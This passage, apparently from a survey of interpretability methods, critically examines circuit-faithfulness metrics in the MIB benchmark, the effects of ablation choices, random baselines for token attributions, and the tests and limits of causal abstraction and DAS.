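Faithfulness also depends on the size of the circuit, since the whole model always scores 1. *MIB* therefore has each method rank the model's components, and builds circuits from the ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$. The benchmark summarises the curve with the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

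$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. Mueller and colleagues use two metrics because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, which is what CPR measures. Others wanted to find every component with a strong effect, including those that make the model worse at the task. For this purpose the circuit should match the model, which is what CMD measures. To build circuits for CPR, the benchmark uses the connections with the highest scores. For CMD, it uses those with the largest absolute scores.

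The two can disagree about which method is better. Here are two invented curves with four points each:

| Proportion of connections | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area between two neighbouring points is roughly the distance between them times the average of their heights. For method A this gives

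$$\mathrm{CPR} = 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 1.15 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 1.015,$$
$$\mathrm{CMD} = 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.205.$$

Method B has a CPR of 0.855 and a CMD of 0.045. Method A has a better CPR only because its third circuit scores higher than the full model, which also gives it a worse CMD.

If a method's circuits matched the model perfectly at all ten of *MIB*'s sizes, its CPR would be 0.999. A CPR clearly above 1 therefore means that at least some of the circuits overshot the model. The highest CPR in *MIB*'s original results is 3.20, on the Mary-and-John task with Gemma-2 2B, so those circuits scored the right answer much further above the wrong one than the model did.

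Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Half of the range of $k$ lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%, and less than 1% lies below a size of 1%. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half of the model, then rises linearly to 1, so the area under the curve is a triangle of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. By the same reasoning, its CMD should be 0.75. Random circuits in GPT-2 small score exactly 0.25 and 0.75.

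This weighting is strange for a field that looks for small circuits. Arora and colleagues propose a compactness score that puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale and counts how often the circuit scores the right answer higher, so that overshooting does not raise the compactness score. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) also uses a logarithmic scale but keeps the faithfulness ratio, capped at 1.

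In one example, two rankings were compared on a test of subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward. The second recovered nothing until the circuits reached about 1% of the model, and then overshot. The second ranking had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scored higher on the capped logarithmic score (0.76 against 0.59).

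Each replacement loses some information. A cap hides overshoot, whereas CMD counts it as an error. Counting right answers misses effects that appear in the logit difference but are too small to change the answer.

### How the ablation changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such ratio:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
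- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to ablate at every token or only at chosen ones
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven published analyses and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task, which had originally reached 87% of the model's score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher percentages. Taking replacement values from another prompt instead of an average lowered them, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Ablating at every token also lowered the percentages. Some combinations of these choices gave results above 100%, and others below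 0%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher results than averaging the logit differences before calculating the percentage.

The scores behind the 87% average also varied a lot between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. These outliers probably come from prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right name, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

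A compiled network shows why some of this sensitivity is unavoidable. In the program that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x", the attention head uses each token's position, which it receives through a connection from the input. The positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so the connection seems essential. The network therefore has a different "true" circuit for each of these ablations.

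An earlier study tested three discovery algorithms on this network and another compiled one. It used the zero-ablation circuits as the answer key, although the algorithms replaced activations with those from other prompts, or approximated the effect of doing so. None fully recovered the circuits. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match the algorithms' type of ablation, and adapted two of the algorithms to score connections directly, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

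In their interpretation, the ablation helps define the task. For the Mary-and-John sentences, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever leads the model to predict a name as the next word. Averaging over similar sentences leaves that part in place and tests only the choice between names. The counterfactual input also helps define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual replaces one name with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. *MIB* therefore fixes the counterfactual for each input.

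This explains some of the disagreement, because scores based on different ablations can measure different things, but it doesn't explain all of it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. The test that best fits their description, which ablates connections at specific tokens, gave a median well above 100%. It is also hard to see what difference in the task could correspond to a different order of averaging.

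### MIB's circuit track

*MIB* tests circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The benchmark doesn't test models on tasks they can't do, so GPT-2 is tested only on the Mary-and-John sentences. Anyone can submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. For the Mary-and-John task, that set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

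Mueller and colleagues measure circuit size in connections so that they can compare circuits made of different units. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing connections, and a single neuron counts as a proportional fraction of that number.

The table shows CMD for a selection of methods and tasks, where lower scores are better. In the last column, which comes from a small model with a known circuit, higher scores are better. Exact edge patching uses a separate run for each connection to measure the effects that edge attribution patching estimates. Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections to keep. Information flow routes use no interventions and are based on how similar one component's output is to the next one's input.

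| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, easy science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
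| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution by neuron | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across CMD and CPR. Attribution by neuron did much worse, probably because each component has many outgoing connections, which keeps these circuits from being as sparse. Information flow routes usually beat the random ranking, but not on the Mary-and-John sentences with Gemma (0.75 against 0.69) or Llama (0.83 against 0.74). The larger models have no scores for exact patching, which would take too long, or for uniform gradient sampling, which would need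 too much memory.

### Comparison with a known circuit

The model behind the last column has six layers with four attention heads each. Mueller and colleagues trained it to implement a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit, much like the *INTERPBENCH* models were trained to implement theirs. The score is the area under the ROC curve, as in *INTERPBENCH*.

This column ranks some methods differently. On GPT-2, edge attribution did far better with counterfactual ablation (a CMD of 0.03) than with mean ablation (0.29), but on the known circuit it did slightly better with mean ablation (0.78 versus 0.73). Exact edge patching had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 but the worst score on the known circuit, below even the random ranking.

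Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do well on CMD, because the benchmark also uses it to calculate CMD. Scoring against known connections involves no ablation, so this advantage disappears. That explains why counterfactual ablation didn't score highest on the known circuit, but not why mean ablation did. The difference may be noise, since all these scores come from one small model. The random ranking should score 0.5 on average and scored 0.44, which suggests that gaps of this size can arise by chance.

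They offer two explanations for the exact patching results. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

Later work supports the second explanation and suggests that the problem is general. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by patching one component also contains interaction terms, which depend on the state of other components. As a result, patching can miss some components and exaggerate others, so it can rank them in the wrong order even when the effects are measured exactly. *Slaying the Hydra* gives an example with GPT-2 small's name-copying heads and their backups. In ordinary patching, the main heads had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers also prevented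 later components from compensating, the main heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

However, neither explanation fully accounts for a score of 0.28. Having fewer examples adds noise, which should pull the score towards 0.5, not far below it. Interactions should hurt edge attribution too, because it scores connections one at a time and approximates what exact patching measures, but it reached 0.73. Uniform gradient sampling, which considers many connections at once, did no better than edge attribution.

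A score of 0.28 means that exact patching ranked a false connection above a true one about 72% of the time. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, close to what most of the other methods scored. The low score might come from a problem with the sign of the effects, which is only a guess but worth checking.

Measuring the CMD of these methods on the known-circuit model itself would also help. If exact patching scored badly on CMD there too, the two scores would agree, and its success on GPT-2 would be the exception. Its poor CMD on Qwen is some evidence for this. If it scored well, CMD would be giving good scores to circuits that behave like the model but consist of the wrong connections.

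### The shared task and the leaderboard

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop used *MIB* for an open competition. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One team's best entry averaged the scores from three kinds of edge attribution and a method that learns which connections to prune. On the Mary-and-John task, it reached a CPR of 2.43 with GPT-2 and 1.88 with Qwen. The competition's tables list figures for older methods that match *MIB*'s results on its public test set, but the entries ran on the private one. On the private set, integrated gradients over inputs had scored lower than the ensemble, with 1.89 for GPT-2 and 1.73 for Qwen. But exact edge patching had scored 2.39 with GPT-2, so the ensemble barely improved on the best earlier result for that model.

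A second team noticed that a connection could seem helpful on some examples and harmful on others. It recalculated the scores on repeated samples of the training data and kept only connections whose scores had a stable sign. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for connections with positive scores. This method had a CMD of 0.08 or less on every combination the team entered except Llama on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 0.45. Plain edge attribution had scored 0.12 on the same private set.

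The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, which was not much better than the score for random circuits.

Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable. CMD had little room to improve on the Mary-and-John task, where several older methods already scored 0.03 or less. The improvements in CPR are harder to interpret because the scores were already well above 1. An increase from 1.89 to 2.43 means that the circuits, which already favoured the right answer more than the model did, now favour it even more strongly. The new methods may be better at picking out helpful components, but their circuits do not match the model more closely.

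Matryoshka attribution, the current leader, was developed by Arora and colleagues and learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, replaces most of the activity outside the top-ranked components with counterfactual values, and adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference. It averaged 5.6 on the leaderboard's CPR, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

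Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the circuits released with Matryoshka attribution on *MIB*'s twelve combinations of model and task. The sum of $1 - \mathrm{CMD}$ over the twelve was 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution and 9.1 for their own method, JuntaLearner, which correspond to average CMDs of about 0.92 and 0.24. Random circuits in *MIB* score between 0.68 and 0.75, though the comparison is rough because those circuits consist of connections and the ones in this test consist of whole components. Still, Matryoshka attribution, the method with the best CPR, seems to match the models no better than random circuits do.

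This follows from the training objective, since the logit difference has no upper limit. Users of Matryoshka attribution can choose a different loss. A loss that penalised any difference from the model would presumably produce more faithful circuits.

The training objective also affects how necessary the circuits are. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared the two methods on 15 other combinations, using their capped logarithmic score. Matryoshka attribution, which trains by ablating what is outside the circuit, did better on faithfulness in eight of them. JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit itself, and removing its circuits did more damage in twelve.

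### Comparing explanations with random ones

Random baselines are common in work on circuits. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This test is easy for small circuits to pass because a small random set of connections usually does nothing, as the random scores in *MIB* suggest.

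The comparison is harder to win when the explanation is a set of important words, since a random fifth of a short sentence may well include a word that matters. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested such explanations for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, removed the others, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

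$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction, $x$ is the full text, $x_r$ is the text with only the chosen tokens kept, and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. The formula has the same form as the faithfulness ratio for circuits. In the paper's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The explanation therefore retains $0.22/0.28$, or 79%, of the signal.

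On its own, 79% is hard to interpret because other pairs of words might do just as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same size and report a win rate, which is the share of those sets that the explanation beats. An explanation that beats 46 of the 50 has a win rate of 92%. A useless explanation would have a win rate of about 50%.

They tested two attribution methods, one based on attention and one on gradients, on four English datasets. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those used the gradient method. In the film example, the gradient method picked "a" and "movie", and every random set did better.

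Basu and Chakraborty call explanations with win rates below 50% "anti-faithful". This seems too strong for most of the 18. Only two fell below 40%, the threshold for "anti-faithful" in their own chart, where 40% to 60% counts as random. A safer conclusion is that many of these explanations were no better than picking words at random, which would have been hard to see without the random baseline.

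Deleting most of a sentence leaves an unnatural fragment, so the researchers also tried filling the gaps with text from other examples. In the film example, this cut the win rate for "gorgeous" and "seductive" from 92% to 44%. The largest change in the English tests was for attention-based explanations of Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate there fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. On long film reviews, most models had higher win rates with the gaps filled. Differences were typically small, with a median of 1.7 percentage points for attention on short texts. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both versions and putting more trust in results that agree, which seems sensible given how much the choice of ablation matters for circuits.

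The annotators of e-SNLI also marked the words they thought justified each answer. For the three models compared, agreement with these marks had almost no correlation with the win rate ($|r| < 0.04$). This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human answer keys, but one of the three models was GPT-2, which got only 31% of the answers right with the standard prompt, about what guessing would achieve with three possible answers. There was therefore little reason to expect GPT-2 to rely on the marked words.

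## Causal evidence from interventions

Scores for circuits show whether a set of components can do a task, but not what any of the components represents. Researchers make claims about representation at three levels of strength:

1. An activation contains some information.
2. The model uses that information.
3. The information plays the role of a particular variable in an algorithm.

A very small network shows how an activation can contain information that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that takes a number $x$ and computes

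$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output $y$ always equals $x$. A linear probe can read $x$ from $h_1$ perfectly, even on new inputs, but $h_1$ has a weight of zero, so changing it never changes the output. A probe on $h_3$, which does carry $x$ to the output, would score the same. The difference is visible in the weights here, but finding it in a large network takes an intervention.

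An intervention can show that a model uses an activation without showing what the model uses it for. For example, replacing the entire residual stream at the last token in a late layer of a language model with its value from another prompt will generally produce the other prompt's answer. This large effect doesn't single out any one variable, because the replaced vector contains everything that determines the answer.

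### Probes and trained directions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tests how well the directions that different methods find can control a model's grammar. The benchmark has 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from an older collection of grammar tests. Each task supplies pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For example, "The author near the senators" takes "is", and "The authors near the senators" takes "are". Each method uses 400 examples to find a direction, which is then tested on 100 others.

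Every method supplies a single direction $a$ of length 1, and the intervention is the same for all of them. If $h$ is the activation on the base input and $h'$ the activation on the counterfactual input, the new activation is

$$h + (h'\cdot a - h\cdot a)\,a.$$

This replaces the part of $h$ along $a$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap shifts the odds towards the counterfactual's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the swap changes the model's probability for "is" from 0.8 to 0.2 and for "are" from 0.1 to 0.6. The odds go from 8 to 1 in favour of "is" to 3 to 1 in favour of "are", so the score is $\log(8 \times 3) \approx 3.2$. For each layer, the benchmark uses the position in the sentence with the largest effect, then averages the scores over layers.

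These are the average scores for the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B:

| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's direction does influence the model, with an effect of 3.42 that multiplies the odds by about 31, but the direction DAS finds has an effect of 9.95, which multiplies them by about 21,000. Linear discriminant analysis gives a clearer reason not to judge a direction's influence on the model by how well it classifies. It starts from the same two class averages as the difference in means, then corrects for how activations vary within each class. This correction should help it tell the classes apart, but its effect on the model was less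 than a tenth of that of the difference in means.

DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only method trained on the model's outputs after the swap, so it might create an effect instead of finding one. To check, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give" and repeated the test. A singular subject has no natural link to "dog", so any success on this control task shows what effect the method can create by itself. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task.

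Measured by selectivity, the probe did better than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The probe's selectivity was higher than its effect, which can happen only if some of its swaps pushed the control words in the wrong direction. DAS also found effects in a newly initialised model that had not been trained.

Selectivity is a somewhat harsh test, since a method that can force an arbitrary association may still have found the right direction on the real task. The two methods also located the information in largely the same places. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the negation makes "any" a possible next word. Both methods traced this information from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. The size of an effect in DAS seems to be weaker evidence than its location.

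### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to features of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching features always lead to the same output. Nobody can test every possible change, so researchers use interchange interventions. The share of these interventions on which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

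$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{A}, V, x, x') = \mathrm{II}(\mathcal{N}, \Pi(V), x, x')\Big].$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs of base and counterfactual inputs, $V$ is a variable in the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, and $\Pi(V)$ is the matching feature in the network $\mathcal{N}$. The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

In an addition example from Mueller and colleagues, replacing the carry in 17 + 25, which is 1, with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the ones digit stays at 2.

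When researchers swap the proposed feature in the network, the network's answer gives a clue to what the feature carries:

| Network's answer | Likely content of the feature |
|---|---|
| 42 | Nothing that affects the sum |
| 32 | The carry alone |
| 37 | The carry and the ones digit of the answer |
| 77 | The whole answer |

Only an answer of 32 counts as agreement. The accuracy covers many pairs because a single case proves little. Even a score of 100% would show only that the algorithm predicts the network's answers for the kinds of swap in the test set.

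### Searching for variables in MIB

*MIB* has a separate track for this kind of claim. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The counterfactuals separate these two variables by changing both. Suppose the base question has options A to D and D is correct, while the counterfactual has options P to S and Q, the second option, is correct. When the feature's value is copied from the counterfactual into the base run, the model should answer B if the feature carries the position and Q if it carries the letter.

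For the Mary-and-John sentences, the variables are the position and identity of the repeated name. The algorithm here predicts the gap between the model's scores for the two names, so the benchmark reports mean squared error instead of accuracy.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two columns show squared errors. The masks differ only in the coordinates available to them.

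| Method | Answer position, Gemma | Answer position, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Name's position, GPT-2 | Name's identity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask on raw coordinates | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 2.24 | 2.33 |
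| Mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | – | – |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS did best overall. SAE features did worse than the raw coordinates they were supposed to improve on, both on multiple choice and on easy science questions. The masks for both were trained on the same examples with the same objective, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It doesn't show whether SAEs fail because they miss the variable or because they reconstruct the activations imperfectly. PCA may have had too little data, since the multiple-choice task has only about 100 training examples.

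An average over layers includes layers where the variable may not be present at the chosen token, so even a perfect method could score below 100%. The best layer's score avoids this problem but can make a crude method look good. For example, swapping the whole vector reached 100% for the answer's letter in both Gemma and Llama, slightly above DAS in Gemma (97%), presumably because the vector at the last token already holds the finished answer in some late layer.

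Mueller and colleagues see the results on GPT-2 as evidence that the name's position and identity can be separated. The evidence looks modest, because a squared error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5, and Makelov and colleagues measured an average gap of only about 3.5 between the two names on similar sentences.

### When a search fails

A feature with no effect would probably still get a carry score of about 25%. In half of the test pairs, the counterfactual is a random sum, so the carry differs about half the time. In the other half, the carry seems to always differ, although the paper's description is inconsistent on this point.

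Copying the counterfactual's whole answer could score higher still. In one of the paper's example pairs, the base is 17 + 75 and the counterfactual is 11 + 71. Setting the carry to 0 changes the base's answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. If the other pairs of this kind work the same way, copying would get all of them right and almost none of the random ones, for a total near 50%.

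By this calculation, Gemma's averages of 29% to 33% are close to what a feature with no effect would score, and Mueller and colleagues describe them as chance. Llama's average of 54% with DAS is barely above the score for copying, and only the result for its best layer, 65%, is even weak evidence of a carry.

There are at least three possible explanations for the failure:

- The models may not represent a carry. A model could estimate the rough size of a sum and work out its last digit separately, then combine the two. Gemma also answers only 65% of the addition questions correctly, although the test uses only questions it gets right.
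- The carry may exist in a form that no rotation can isolate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this possibility too.
- The search may have looked in the wrong place. It covered the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, so the carry could be at another token or spread over several.

The score is consistent with each of these explanations. A useful control would be to train a small network to contain a carry, as Gupta and colleagues did with other algorithms, and run DAS on it. If DAS found the planted carry easily, its failure on Gemma would be stronger evidence that Gemma has none.

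Success can be ambiguous too, and two objections to causal abstraction concern high scores rather than low ones.

### Dormant pathways

The tiny network from the start of this section also shows how a swap can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. For a base input of 1 and a counterfactual of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we swap along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two sets of hidden values differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the swap adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

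Swapping $h_3$ also gives 5, so both directions would have perfect interchange intervention accuracy. But the diagonal combines $h_1$, which varies but has no effect, with $h_2$, which could have an effect but is always 0 in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call $h_2$ dormant. Swapping along the diagonal uses the variation in $h_1$ to make $h_2$ nonzero.

They found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the direction that encodes which of the two names came first, once in the activations inside the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above that the model favours the wrong name.

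| What the researchers swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 internal activations, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of activity have no effect on its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on those dimensions. Swapping the entire MLP activation had a slight opposite effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. DAS found an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones.

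Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) make two main points in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The first is that removing the silent part is a bad test, because it can reject directions that are plainly right. In the tiny network, $h_3$ obviously carries the number, but most of its direction counts as silent because the output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$. Swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the swap has only 20% of its original effect.

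This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping along the line it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5 and $h_3$ passes, but so does the suspicious diagonal, because only one direction in this network affects the output. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$, so neither version of the test separates the two in this example.

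Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the coordinates can swap the roles of the diagonal and $h_3$. They argue that this point does not apply to a real model, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

In GPT-2, the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own work, they routinely see much higher accuracies, around 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

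Swapping the whole MLP activation seems more informative than either side's argument about the silent part. If the MLP normally passed later layers information about which name came first, the swap should have had some effect in the expected direction. Another part of the MLP could have cancelled the signal exactly, but then the MLP as a whole would still contribute nothing.

Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion", because the direction's effect is a real fact about the network. That is true, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. This concern applies less to most of the results in *CausalGym* and *MIB*, which come from the residual stream, because all information has to pass through it and earlier components can't bypass the swap.

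### Maps that fit any network

DAS looks for variables only in rotated coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a variable could in principle have a more complicated encoding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that dropping the restriction makes the definition almost empty. If any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

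- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Each layer could produce any output, given the right activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can work roughly like a lookup table. Every input leaves a distinct activation, so the map can assign to each activation the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, it can output an activation that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm's structure is then in the map and need not be in the network.

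The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names in sentences like the Mary-and-John ones and picks the answer accordingly. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly. It also aligned with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

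In another experiment, a small network determined whether two pairs of vectors were either both equal or both unequal. When a rotation was used to find the variables, accuracy fell sharply in the last of three layers, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map.

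One algorithm for the same task, which copies the first vector into a variable, stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because the maps were not flexible enough. More importantly, the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. This suggests that it had partly memorised the names, and that testing on new ones is a useful safeguard.

The obvious reply is to restrict the map to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a rotation rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the beginning. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. The rotation also sometimes did better than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to think the features are encoded linearly.

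According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained language model was then known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Most searches have used linear methods, which weakens the evidence that language models encode these variables linearly.

### Non-linear methods in the shared task

The 2025 competition built on *MIB* shows why the dilemma matters for a leaderboard. One team entered the causal-variable track with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, a simple non-linear function, and the other also adds a small MLP. The table gives the accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over layers. The first three rows come from questions about cities.

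| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the answer | 77 | – | 81 |
| Letter of the answer | 94 | – | 95 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains on cities are large, but the theorem makes them hard to interpret. They could mean that the new methods found variables that DAS had missed, or that the featurisers learned to compute part of the answer themselves. Arad and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for more validation. Running the same methods on a copy of Llama with random weights, or with arbitrary answers as in *CausalGym*, would test this directly. If the scores stayed high, the gains would provide little evidence about Llama.

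Two details make it less likely that the featuriser was creating the variable itself. If it were, the MLP's extra flexibility should have helped, but the version with the MLP did no better on cities than the simpler one. Arad and colleagues also say that the MLP is active only during training. If the final featuriser is close to an ordinary rotation, the non-linearity mainly helped to find a good subspace, and the theorem applies less directly.

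The method's failure on the carry doesn't show whether Llama has one. A flexible enough map could have scored well even if Llama had no carry, so the failure shows only that the method's map was not that flexible.

### Concepts in the input text

Causal questions also arise about the input. A company that uses a language model to screen job applications may want to know how much an applicant's race affects the decision, whatever happens inside the model. Many explanation methods estimate such effects, but checking the estimates requires a second version of the application, as it would have been if the applicant's race were different.

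For an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, people rewrote short restaurant reviews. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generate the texts from an explicit causal model, so they know how each text was produced. The three LIBERTy datasets contain job applicants' personal statements, interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, and descriptions of symptoms from people seeking a diagnosis.

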